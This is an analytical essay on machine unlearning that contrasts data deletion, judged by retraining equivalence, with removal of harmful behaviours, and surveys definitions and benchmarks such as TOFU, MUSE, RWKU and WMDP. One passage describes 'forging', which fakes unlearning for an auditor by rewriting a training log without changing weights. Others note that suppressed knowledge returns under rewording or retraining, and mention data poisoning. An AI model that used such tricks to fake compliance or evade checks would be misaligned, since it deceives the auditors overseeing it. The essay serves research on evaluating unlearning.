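# Why retraining-equivalence definitions of machine unlearning do not fit harmful-behaviour removal

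## Unlearning defined as matching a retrained model

Machine unlearning methods alter a trained model to remove something it learned in training. The field began with requests to delete personal data. More recently, researchers have also used the term for removing unwanted knowledge and behaviour from large language models.

"Unlearning" is used for two different goals. Data deletion means removing the influence of specified training examples. For example, a woman who let a hospital use her medical records may ask for them to be deleted after the hospital has trained a diagnostic model on them. She may have no complaint about the model's outputs. Behaviour removal means making a model stop acting in a specified way, whatever the cause. For example, a developer may want its chat assistant to stop giving reckless medical advice, such as telling people with chest pain to sleep it off. The developer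 may not know which training texts, if any, led to that advice.

Researchers working on data deletion settled on a precise standard of success called retraining equivalence. A method meets it if the resulting model is exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. The word "unlearning" has carried over into many papers on behaviour removal, and some of them also use the standard.

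### Deletion requests and the cost of retraining

The legal background is the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten", in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles a person to obtain "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" on certain grounds. These include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data no longer needed for the purpose for which they were collected, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists the right among the most frequently exercised data-protection rights.

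Lawyers still debate whether the article applies to trained models, according to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They observe that machine-learning researchers often take it to cover both the training examples and the models trained on them. They consider it an extreme reading to require a company to destroy a model trained on thousands of people's data because one of them asked for deletion. So the research question became how to remove one person's data from a model and keep the rest.

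*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people. It said that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection. Deleting the participants' records from the database would have protected them only from future models, because the existing ones had already learned from those records. Trained models can leak private information. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) cites an attack on a model that recommended doses of the drug warfarin, in which an attacker with some demographic information about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

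Cao and Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" for making systems undo the effects of a piece of data "so that all future operations run as if the data had never existed". The obvious way to do this is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but they objected that this was too slow. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, on a real data set from Huawei took more than a day, while their method took less than a second.

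Cao and Yang's method works because Zozzle's classifier is built from counts. To estimate how likely a malicious program is to contain a certain feature, the classifier divides M, the number of malicious training programs with that feature, by N, the number of all malicious training programs. If the system has stored both counts, it can forget one malicious program with the feature by replacing M/N with (M − 1)/(N − 1). Retraining would give exactly the same number. Cao and Yang also measured what share of test inputs received the same prediction from the unlearned system and a retrained one. The share was 100% for three of their four systems and 99.4% for the fourth, a spam filter for social networks. Identical predictions counted as a match even when they were wrong.

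Neural networks have no such counts to subtract from. They learn in many small steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so one example affects every later update. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) limited how far this effect can spread. Their scheme, SISA, splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by voting. To delete an example, the owner retrains only the model for its shard, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the example was added. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a data set of purchases, but only 1.36 times as fast on the image collection ImageNet, where accuracy also fell substantially. All of these methods aim to match the result of retraining with less computation.

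### The definition

Let D be the training data. The forget set S is the part of D that the owner has to delete, and the retain set D ∖ S is the rest. The training algorithm A turns a dataset into a model, so A(D) is the original model. The reference model A(D ∖ S) is the one the owner would get by retraining from scratch on the retain set. The unlearning algorithm U takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns the unlearned model U(A(D), S, D).

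Unlearning is exact when the unlearned model U(A(D), S, D) has the same probability distribution as A(D ∖ S), the model retrained without S. Ginart and colleagues stated this condition for deleting a single example. Retraining satisfies it trivially, which is why they treat deletion as a problem of computational efficiency.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use a looser condition with two tolerances, ε and δ, which comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate it in a simpler form. An algorithm U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models,

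Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ.

Here R is the set of models that have a given property. For every such property, the chance that unlearning produces a model with it must be close to the chance that retraining does. The factor e^ε sets how far the two chances may differ in proportion, and δ allows a small fixed difference on top of that. When ε and δ are both zero, the condition becomes exact unlearning.

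Suppose ε = 0.1, so that e^ε is about 1.105, and δ = 0.01. Let R be the set of models that output the woman's diagnosis when someone types in her name, and suppose 2% of retrained models do so by chance. The second inequality then allows at most 1.105 × 0.02 + 0.01, or about 3.2%, of unlearned models to be in R. The first inequality requires at least about 0.9% to be in R.

The floor matters a great deal for the developer. Suppose the developer names some training texts as S, but the reckless advice has a different cause, so 90% of retrained models still give it. Let R be the set of models that do not give it. Retraining produces a model in R 10% of the time, so unlearning may do so at most 1.105 × 0.10 + 0.01 of the time, or about 12%. The definition therefore requires at least about 88% of unlearned models to keep giving reckless advice, and an algorithm that reliably removed this behaviour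 would fail it.

### Why the comparison is between distributions

The probabilities in these inequalities range over training runs. Training twice on the same data produces two different models, because the starting weights and the grouping and order of the examples are random. On large systems, the timing of parallel processors can also change the result.

Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model reveals little about whether unlearning worked. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data can have different parameters, and that models trained on different data can have the same parameters. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives a simple example of the second case, in which all the data points lie on a straight line, so removing one does not change the fitted line.

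Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an owner can exploit this in neural networks. Each training step uses the average gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) over a small batch of examples, and quite different batches can have almost the same average. An owner can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contained a deleted example with a batch that doesn't but gives nearly the same step. The new log describes a training run on the retain set that ends at the original model, so the owner could claim to have unlearned the data without changing any weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and demonstrated it on standard models and datasets. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that an auditor has to inspect the procedure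 the owner ran because the final weights can't show whether the data was unlearned.

Retraining equivalence is a property of the process that produced a model, not of the model itself. This makes the definition awkward for anyone who has one deployed model and wants to know whether it is safe.

### Why the standard suits privacy

The standard fits the woman who withdraws her records well. Her request specifies S, since the hospital can look up her records. She objects that the model still carries the influence of data she has taken back, and she can object to that even if the model never outputs anything about her. The reference model is free of this influence by construction, provided that nothing in the retain set was derived from her records. It would be the right model to compare with even if it were inaccurate or harmful in other ways.

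The standard also lets the model keep what it learned from other patients. If the diagnostic model learned from thousands of them that a certain pattern in a scan means pneumonia, it will probably still diagnose her scan correctly after retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that an unlearned model should do so too. Unlearning has to remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on S, which they illustrate with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can memorise the wrong label, but a model that never saw it would be very unlikely to predict "chair".

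The standard covers only the influence of the deleted data. Ginart and colleagues remark that an operation could publish the entire remaining dataset and still count as valid deletion. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that a company could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because generative models generalise beyond their examples. That kind of result can satisfy a privacy request, but not a request to stop the model from drawing Spiderman.

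Early researchers also had unwanted behaviour in mind. Cao and Yang wanted operators to be able to repair a malware detector after an attacker had slipped misleading samples into its training data. Retraining is a sensible target there because the operator has found the bad samples and knows that they caused the trouble. Bourtoule and colleagues left such attacks out of their work because their guarantee was far stricter than the problem required. An operator repairing a model after such an attack needs to recover the lost accuracy and does not need proof that the samples left no trace. Liu makes the same distinction, arguing that access revocation may call for proof, while correcting a model can be useful without any formal guarantee, much as companies already deploy models that they judge sufficiently safe.

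### Membership inference as the matching test

Evaluators cannot directly compare two distributions over whole networks, so they look for a difference that an observer could detect. They usually use membership inference, an attack in which someone who has a record and can query a model tries to determine whether the record was in the training data. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about similar ones they did not.

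To turn the attack into a matching test, the evaluator runs it on unlearned and retrained models and compares the results. If the attack flags the woman's record as training data more often on the unlearned models, some of the record's influence remains. The (ε, δ) definition limits how large the gap can be. Let R be the set of models on which the attack answers "yes, she was in the data". If 5% of retrained models fall in R, where that answer is always wrong for them, then with the tolerances used above, at most about 6.5% of unlearned models can. A gap in the other direction is also a failure, because a model that performs worse on her record than one that never saw it shows that it has been tampered with.

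The test is laborious to run properly. Liu describes a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which entrants received a small image network trained on faces and wrote an algorithm to produce 512 unlearned versions of it. The organisers compared these with 512 secretly retrained networks, using an attack to estimate an ε for each forgotten face. On the resulting score, where higher is better, retrained networks reached about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and a simple baseline about 0.06, so even the best entry was still clearly distinguishable from retraining. The network was tiny by the standards of language models, and training hundreds of large language models for such a comparison is infeasible for almost everyone. MUSE, a benchmark for language models, uses a lighter version of the test, which compares the success of membership inference on the unlearned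 model with its success on a retrained one (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026, *Position*).

Deletion can compromise privacy even when the resulting model perfectly matches a retrained one. Neel and colleagues note that an attacker who sees the model both before and after a deletion can sometimes learn more about the deleted person than from either model alone, because the usual definitions do not limit what the two models reveal together.

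### What has to be settled first

The inequalities can only be applied if S is a named subset of D, since otherwise there is no retain set and no reference model. The woman's request names such a subset. The developer is more likely to write or collect some examples of reckless advice and use those instead, and they may never have been in the training data. If they were, they are probably a small sample of the full source set, which is all the training examples that capture the behaviour.

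The definition also has to fix the training procedure A, including the architecture, the number of passes through the data and the order of the data. These choices can affect the result, so "the model trained without S" does not identify a single model unless they are specified.

Definitions also differ in how they measure closeness to a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues give a general requirement that the distance between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models must not exceed a tolerance τ. They accept many distance measures and allow the comparison to be between parameters or between outputs on some set of prompts. Neel and colleagues also consider what the observer can see, distinguishing algorithms whose published model matches retraining from stricter ones whose entire saved state does. These definitions don't specify how small the tolerance should be, and Liu asks who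 gets to decide that.

### Training stages, and what a developer might want removed

For a language model, A is a series of training stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and the network learns most of its general knowledge at this stage. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the network further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

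The difficulty of retraining without S depends heavily on the stage at which S entered. If S belongs to the fine-tuning data, the developer can go back to the saved pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. Liu therefore considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than pretraining data. In pretraining, even finding S can be hopeless, because a fact such as who the American president is appears in news articles, books and casual messages, in countless wordings. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of the training data itself, so removing one early answer makes its later answers somewhat different and changes the rest of the data. It is then unclear whether retraining without S should reuse the old answers or collect new ones.

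Developers also want to remove different kinds of things. Knowledge is information a model can draw on, such as which drugs are dangerous in combination. A capability is something the model can do if given a clever prompt or further training. A propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. WMDP, a benchmark that tests models on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, covers knowledge and capability. Yoon and colleagues describe how a model could lose knowledge but keep a related capability. A model trained on somebody's unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems may lose the ability to answer those problems but keep the general reasoning skill it gained from them.

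The reckless assistant's problem is its propensity to give reckless advice. It may know what chest pain can mean, and may give sound advice when a user asks it to answer as a careful doctor would. Its developer wants to keep that knowledge and capability, and would gain nothing from a model retrained without medical texts, which might be reckless out of ignorance.

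## The view that only data deletion should be called unlearning

Yoon and colleagues accept that the developer of the reckless assistant has a real problem, but they don't think solving it should be called unlearning. In their position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified forget set's influence, judged by retraining equivalence. They would call work that stops a model from saying or doing something suppression, editing or alignment (training a model to behave as its developer intends).

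People who would reserve the term "unlearning" for data deletion object that papers don't measure what they claim. A paper may begin by citing the right to erasure and then report success because the model no longer answers certain questions. Its readers can't tell whether the method removed the influence of the data or only changed how the model answers those questions. Proponents of this view don't argue that deletion matters more than safety.

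### A dataset or a policy

Unlike a deletion request, which comes with a dataset, a request to remove a behaviour depends on someone's decision about what the model should and shouldn't do. Yoon and colleagues give the example of making a model forget harmful behaviour such as helping people build bombs. The developer has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also a lot of relevant chemistry, and the training data doesn't settle this. Similarly, if a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

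Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, also use "Forgetting Stephen King" as an example, but draw the opposite lesson. Their benchmark tests whether methods can remove a model's knowledge of 200 famous people. They chose people because they thought knowledge about a person would have clearer boundaries than an ability such as hazardous knowledge. They still had to decide where those boundaries were. To check for collateral damage, they needed facts that were closely related to each person but that the model should keep. They found these by following the links on the person's Wikipedia page and filtering the results by popularity and with the help of GPT-4. Another team could reasonably have chosen different boundaries.

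Deletion requests involve judgement too. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. But once the owner has fixed the list of data to delete, a model retrained without that data defines how the unlearned model should behave in every case. By contrast, a developer who has decided that a model must not tell people with chest pain to sleep it off still has to decide about headaches, about characters in a short story, and about a nurse who asks for examples of bad advice.

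Even if the forget set held every reckless text, the deletion could succeed completely and the model could still give reckless advice. Yoon and colleagues therefore say that finding the right forget set is not the developer's core difficulty.

### Five kinds of work that would need another name

Yoon and colleagues sort the work they would rename into five overlapping kinds, according to what each one tries to achieve.

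Likelihood suppression makes chosen outputs less probable. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. Let x be a prompt and y₁, …, y_T the successive words of an unwanted answer. The method adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The sum is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. It has no lower limit, so the formula allows the probability to fall far below what a retrained model would give. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler variant, restrains how far the model drifts, but it measures drift from the original model, not from a retrained one.

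Representation obfuscation disrupts how a model processes a topic, either by distorting its activations (the numbers it computes between prompt and answer) or by training it to give every possible next word nearly the same probability. There is no reason to expect such even probabilities from a model retrained without certain texts on chest pain, which might answer confidently from the texts that remained.

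Knowledge editing trains the model to give a replacement answer, such as "call an ambulance", while leaving its answers to other prompts unchanged. Refusal training teaches it to answer "I don't know". In both cases someone chooses the answer in advance, and a retrained model might well give a different one.

Inference-time interventions leave the weights unchanged. A filter blocks or alters certain prompts or answers, so the old behaviour can return when someone removes or evades the filter. Bogen and colleagues add that such a filter can't be built into published weights, so each developer who uses the model has to install one.

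The developer of the reckless assistant might be satisfied with several of these methods, though none of them is designed to produce the model that retraining would.

### What four benchmarks measure

Yoon and colleagues then ask whether the field's main benchmarks compare unlearned models with retrained ones. The answers differ.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed around that comparison. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. Because the authors don't exist, these profiles are the only source of the facts, and anyone can produce the reference model by repeating the fine-tuning without the profiles to be forgotten. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded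 correct one. A statistical test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models.

Some later papers kept the questions but did not compare the results with a retrained model. *KUDA* (2026), for example, treats a truth ratio near 1 as success, meaning that the model can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones. A retrained model may not have a ratio near 1. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to base each author's name on the place of birth, so a model that has never seen an author's profile might still guess the birthplace from the name.

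*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows how far a low score can be from a retrained model's score. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on BBC articles published after its release. They made the reference model by fine-tuning another copy without the articles to be forgotten. They then measured how closely each model's continuations of those articles matched the real text, and how closely its answers to questions about them matched the correct answers. Some of their results are below.

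| Model | Word-for-word overlap with forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model scores well above zero on articles it never saw, presumably because news prose is predictable and some answers are guessable. Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should ideally behave like the retrained one, but they count lower as better on the two forgetting scores, and by that measure gradient ascent and NPO are perfect. On knowledge of the forgotten articles, however, the original model scored 30.8 points above the retrained model, and these two methods left it 33.1 points below, slightly farther away than before. Lee and colleagues point out that both methods also destroyed the model's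 knowledge of the retained articles.

MUSE's membership-inference score does compare models with the retrained one, and a score of zero is a perfect match. Gradient ascent scored 5.2 on the news articles, barely outside the range of −5 to 5 that Lee and colleagues accept, although the resulting model was useless. *GROM* (2026) reports −3.80 for a method that works by suppressing particular words. A reference model therefore helps only if the comparison covers enough of what the models do.

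Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, made a broader comparison by generating text from the models and comparing the probabilities that the unlearned and reference models gave to it. On TOFU and on a benchmark for image generators, methods with nearly perfect conventional scores produced models that did not match the reference. Many were farther from it than the original model was.

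RWKU has no retrained model. Jin and colleagues consider it very hard to find every training text behind a fact, so they supply only the original model and the name of the person to be forgotten. They suggest having the model write passages about the person and then applying existing unlearning methods to those passages. These passages are not part of the training data, so there is no retain set on which to retrain a model. Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU tests how robustly a method suppresses knowledge.

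They reach a similar verdict on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,668 four-choice questions, according to *TULIP* (2026), and methods score well by lowering the model's accuracy. The benchmark comes with texts to train against, including biomedical papers, but scoring does not compare the model with one retrained without them. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still ranks methods by how far accuracy falls and describes the aim as suppressing hazardous content.

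The criticism is stronger for TOFU and MUSE than for WMDP. A score of zero on TOFU or MUSE is poor evidence for a claim about deletion. For WMDP, the objection is mainly to the word "unlearning". A retrained model could still contain enough knowledge to be dangerous, so a low score may be exactly what the developer wants.

### The unauthorised reasoning traces

Retraining equivalence sometimes requires a model to lose a useful skill. Yoon and colleagues show this with the unauthorised mathematics solutions mentioned earlier, which they call reasoning traces. In their example, another company's model wrote the solutions. That company's terms forbid training a competing model on them, and it later demands that the owner of the trained model unlearn them.

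Suppose the model solves 70% of unfamiliar problems after training on the traces, and would have solved 50% without them. Its owner could train it to refuse every problem in the forget set. A benchmark containing only those problems would then show perfect forgetting, even though the model still solved 70% of unfamiliar ones. Under retraining equivalence, its success rate on unfamiliar problems has to fall to about 50%, because the other 20 points came from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues call this kind of skill a derived capability. They admit that having to remove it is often uncomfortable, but they hold that a method that preserves it isn't unlearning, even though it may be very useful.

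Matching the retrained model can also mean leaving a skill in place. If the retrained model also solved 70% of unfamiliar problems because other data had taught it the same techniques, the unlearned model would have to keep that ability. An evaluator therefore has to compare the two models on problems outside the forget set. Yoon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to cause harm well beyond those examples.

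This result suits the company that wrote the traces, which objects to a competitor benefiting from its work, but it suits the developer of the reckless assistant much less. Suppose the reckless advice came from a health forum that also taught the model to recognise illnesses from patients' descriptions. Retraining without the forum would remove both the recklessness and the skill. A method that removed only the recklessness, as the developer wants, would fail the strict definition because it would preserve a benefit of the deleted data.

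### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, writing from law and policy, draw a similar distinction between removal and suppression. Removal acts on examples the model saw in training, through retraining or an approximation of it, while suppression acts on the model's outputs. Removal can't directly target what they call latent information, which is patterns the model has learned across many examples, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Suppression can target these patterns, but imperfectly.

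Neither suppression nor removal guarantees the other. A model that never reveals a fact may still have it in its weights, so suppression would probably not satisfy a law that explicitly required the removal of training data. Removing data may also leave the outputs much as they were, as in the Spiderman example. Bogen and colleagues also give a real case, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

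Text models can do this even with exact wording. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and identified passages that the models could complete word for word. They then removed those passages from the training data, along with other text that shared short runs of words with them, and pretrained new models from scratch. The new models met the standard for deletion by construction, but they still completed a fraction of the passages verbatim, so they would not satisfy anyone who wanted the text never to appear.

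In safety cases, the owner first has to decide what to remove. Bogen and colleagues accept that some data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are dangerous enough to remove. But someone could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing a few specialist papers may leave that ability intact, while removing all of high-school chemistry would ruin the model for legitimate users. Retraining gives the owner a reference model only after somebody has chosen between these options, which is a policy decision.

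A model that lacks a piece of information can still use it if a user puts it in the prompt. The harm may also depend on what the user already knows. For example, a model might explain one harmless chemical reaction to someone who has the rest of a recipe for a poison. Bogen and colleagues conclude that no change to a model can guarantee safe use. This worry applies mainly to deliberate misuse. But the reckless assistant's users ask for help in good faith and the harm is in the advice itself, so changing the outputs would deal with much more of the problem.

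Removing one set of facts may also change the model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones, and suppression usually affects more than its target.

Yoon and colleagues try to restrict the word "unlearning", but Bogen and colleagues define it loosely enough to include both goals. They suggest that suppression is often what interested parties care about. They advise policymakers to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, since neither approach is likely to give perfect results.

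### Objections and replies

Yoon and colleagues consider the objection that removing a behaviour plainly means "making the model forget" it, so it deserves to be called unlearning. They agree that the goal is valuable and that developers can often pursue it without the training data. But they reply that policy goals like this one rest on choices about scope that the data don't determine, and that using the same word for data deletion and behaviour removal makes results hard to compare. This is a good reply to papers that claim deletion but measure only whether the model withholds an output. It doesn't refute the proposal by Triantafillou and colleagues, who define a reference for the wider comparison as a model that never trained on any example of the behaviour.

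A company might also say that it only needs the model not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this when exposure is the only concern, but they add that rewording a question or training the model a little further often brings suppressed material back.

A more practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for every deletion request, and the original data may no longer be available. Yoon and colleagues reply that a goal can be well defined even when it can't be achieved. In their conference slides, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), they concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly. They recommend using a substitute and stating what it approximates. The substitute could be repeating only the fine-tuning stage, retraining a smaller model, or going back to the last checkpoint before training on the forget set. These substitutes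 work well for TOFU and MUSE, where the data entered during fine-tuning. They don't help a developer who can't say which data caused a behaviour, because they all require knowing what to leave out.

Critics also doubt that the retrained model is the right reference. Without the deleted data it may invent answers, and it may still give the "forgotten" answer if the retain set contains the same information. Yoon and colleagues regard both as proper results of deletion. They say an organisation that also wants the model to withhold what it learned from authorised data is asking for more than deletion. For behaviour removal, this supports the critics' point. A developer who wants the reckless advice to stop, whatever its source, is making that kind of request, so the retrained model is the wrong reference for it.

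The mildest objection is that everyone could keep the word "unlearning" and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Some surveys already make similar distinctions. *SoK* (2025) separates unlearning intended to remove knowledge from unlearning intended to suppress it, and suggests that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks behavioural suppression as the weakest of three levels of unlearning. Yoon and colleagues call qualifiers a reasonable compromise, provided that each is tied to a definite guarantee and suitable evidence. They therefore care less about the word than their title suggests, and would accept "behaviour unlearning" from a researcher who didn't present it as deletion.

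### What a new name leaves unsolved

The proposal does help the developer of the reckless assistant, who no longer has to count the loss of useful medical skill as a success or try to match a retrained model that might be just as reckless. It also lets readers dismiss a claim of deletion based only on a model's refusal to answer.

This view gives the developer no alternative test. Yoon and colleagues say that researchers should assess other goals on their own terms, but they don't say how to do that for a harmful behaviour. Their most demanding checks test for hidden skills and for whether further training brings forgotten material back, and all of them depend on comparison with a retrained model. Without that model, the developer doesn't know how much recovery is too much.

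Yoon and colleagues' list of alternative names also has a gap. Most of the methods on it change or confuse the model's responses to selected prompts. A developer may want to go further and change whatever in the weights produces the reckless advice, so that the advice doesn't return under a new wording or after an unrelated update. That goal is deeper than suppression as they describe it, and it isn't deletion, because it doesn't specify any training data to remove. Calling it "alignment" places it in a very broad field without defining success. For behaviour removal, their view mostly renames the problem, although it rules out one wrong way of measuring success.

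## The view that the retraining standard can be widened to a whole behaviour

Yoon and colleagues leave the developer of the reckless assistant without a standard of success, but Triantafillou and colleagues propose one. They still compare the model with a retrained one, but one retrained without any of the training examples of the unwanted behaviour, including those that nobody has found. The developer supplies only a sample of these examples, and the unlearning method has to generalise from it.

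The proposal is based on the difference between training and learning. Training lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning lowers its expected error on the whole distribution they came from, so the model also does well on unseen examples. The proposal therefore uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, and reserves "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern they represent. Untraining is ordinary retraining equivalence, and "unlearning" in this sense is a wider form of the same standard with a different reference model.

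### How much one example matters

Two measures of a training example's influence explain why the targets differ. Triantafillou and colleagues take the memorization score from Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). For a training example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is

mem(A, D, i) = Pr_{f ∼ A(D)}[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr_{f ∼ A(D ∖ {xᵢ})}[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

Here f is the model produced by one training run. The score is high if models usually give the example its label when they have trained on it and rarely do when they have not. Suppose 95% of models that trained on the photograph of a cat labelled "chair" predict "chair" for it, and only 1% of the other models do. The photograph's score is then 0.94. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat might score 0.01, because models can learn to recognise it from other photographs of cats.

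Cross-influence, which Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) define in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, measures how much including one example changes the predictions on another:

xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr_{f ∼ A(D)}[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ] − Pr_{f ∼ A(D ∖ {xᵢ})}[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ].

Memorization is the special case in which i and j are the same example. Both formulas assume a classifier, but other researchers have extended memorization to language models. Triantafillou and colleagues say their argument applies to any architecture.

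Retraining without a forget set changes almost nothing if its examples have little influence on themselves or on others. If they influence only themselves, the retrained model gets them wrong but treats everything else as before. If they also influence other examples, it does worse on those too. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes whose owner has to delete two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still recognises the deleted circles, because many other circles remain, but fails on the star, because few other stars remain. They assume that a model never trained on any circle or star would fail on all of them.

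### The wider definition

Let B be a behaviour and S_full ⊂ D its full source set, which contains every training example that captures B. The forget set S ⊆ S_full contains some representative examples. For a fixed training algorithm A, an unlearning algorithm U meets the wider definition if

U(A(D), S, D) is indistinguishable in distribution from A(D ∖ S_full).

Ordinary retraining equivalence compares the same unlearned model with A(D ∖ S). The two definitions are equivalent when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. When it doesn't, the algorithm receives the same inputs under both definitions, but the wider definition's target also depends on examples missing from the forget set, which the algorithm has not been told to forget.

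Triantafillou and colleagues call this a sketch and leave open how to measure closeness, though the (ε, δ) inequalities would be one way. They prefer it to the looser labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" because those could describe either a method's input or its result. An algorithm given a few examples might change nothing, remove only those examples or remove a whole concept. Naming a reference model makes clear which of these outcomes counts as success.

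### Fifty dialogues out of a thousand

The targets can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reckless assistant's fine-tuning data contains 1,000 dialogues with reckless medical advice, and reviewers have flagged 50 of them. The original model gives reckless advice in 30% of its answers to medical questions. A model retrained without the 50 flagged dialogues does so in 29%, because it still learns the habit from the other 950. A model retrained without any of the 1,000 does so in 2%.

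Under ordinary retraining equivalence, the target is 29%. If the developer leaves the model unchanged, it misses that target by one percentage point, which satisfies the definition within a modest tolerance if the model hasn't memorised the flagged dialogues. A method that cut the rate to 2% would fail. Under the wider definition, that method could pass, while the unchanged model would miss the target by 28 points.

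The influence formulas need an extension to capture this. Each dialogue may have almost no cross-influence, since its removal leaves 999 others in place, so even the sum of all 1,000 values could be far too small. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the goal as removing the cross-influence of the full source set, which makes sense only if one takes out the whole set at once. For a set T, the natural measure is

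Pr_{f ∼ A(D)}[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ] − Pr_{f ∼ A(D ∖ T)}[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ].

If f(xⱼ) = yⱼ means that the model answers a typical medical question recklessly, this quantity is 0.01 for the 50 flagged dialogues and 0.28 for all 1,000.

A differentially private training algorithm produces nearly the same distribution of models with or without any single record. An unlearning algorithm that returns such a model unchanged therefore provably meets the old definition's (ε, δ) inequalities for deleting one example. But differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning what many records have in common, which here includes the habit of giving reckless advice. To meet the wider definition, the developer would have to change the model substantially.

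The guarantee weakens quickly as the forget set grows. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, Triantafillou and colleagues note that the bound for k records uses kε in place of ε. With ε = 0.1, the chance of any outcome can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 for one dialogue, but up to e⁵, or about 148, for 50 dialogues. The bound is enough to justify inaction for a single deletion, but the case for inaction on the 50 flagged dialogues depends on how the retrained model behaves.

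### Why a membership test misses the behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that membership inference, the usual test for data deletion, is the wrong test for whether a dangerous behaviour has been removed. The attack may fail on every flagged dialogue even though the model has kept everything it learned from unflagged examples of the behaviour. They suggest that running an attack on examples outside the forget set could reveal this.

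That would help only if the model had memorised some of those other examples. In the invented case, it may have memorised none of the 1,000 dialogues, because each closely resembles many others. The attack would then fail on all of them before the developer did anything, and the assistant would still give reckless advice 30% of the time.

The same confusion of targets affects how researchers interpret results. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that models altered with gradient ascent or NPO, the two methods that make chosen answers less probable, stop producing the exact wording they were trained to avoid but still produce paraphrases with the same content. This is a failure if the goal is to remove the content, but it may not be if the goal is to delete one document, since a model retrained without that document might produce the paraphrases too.

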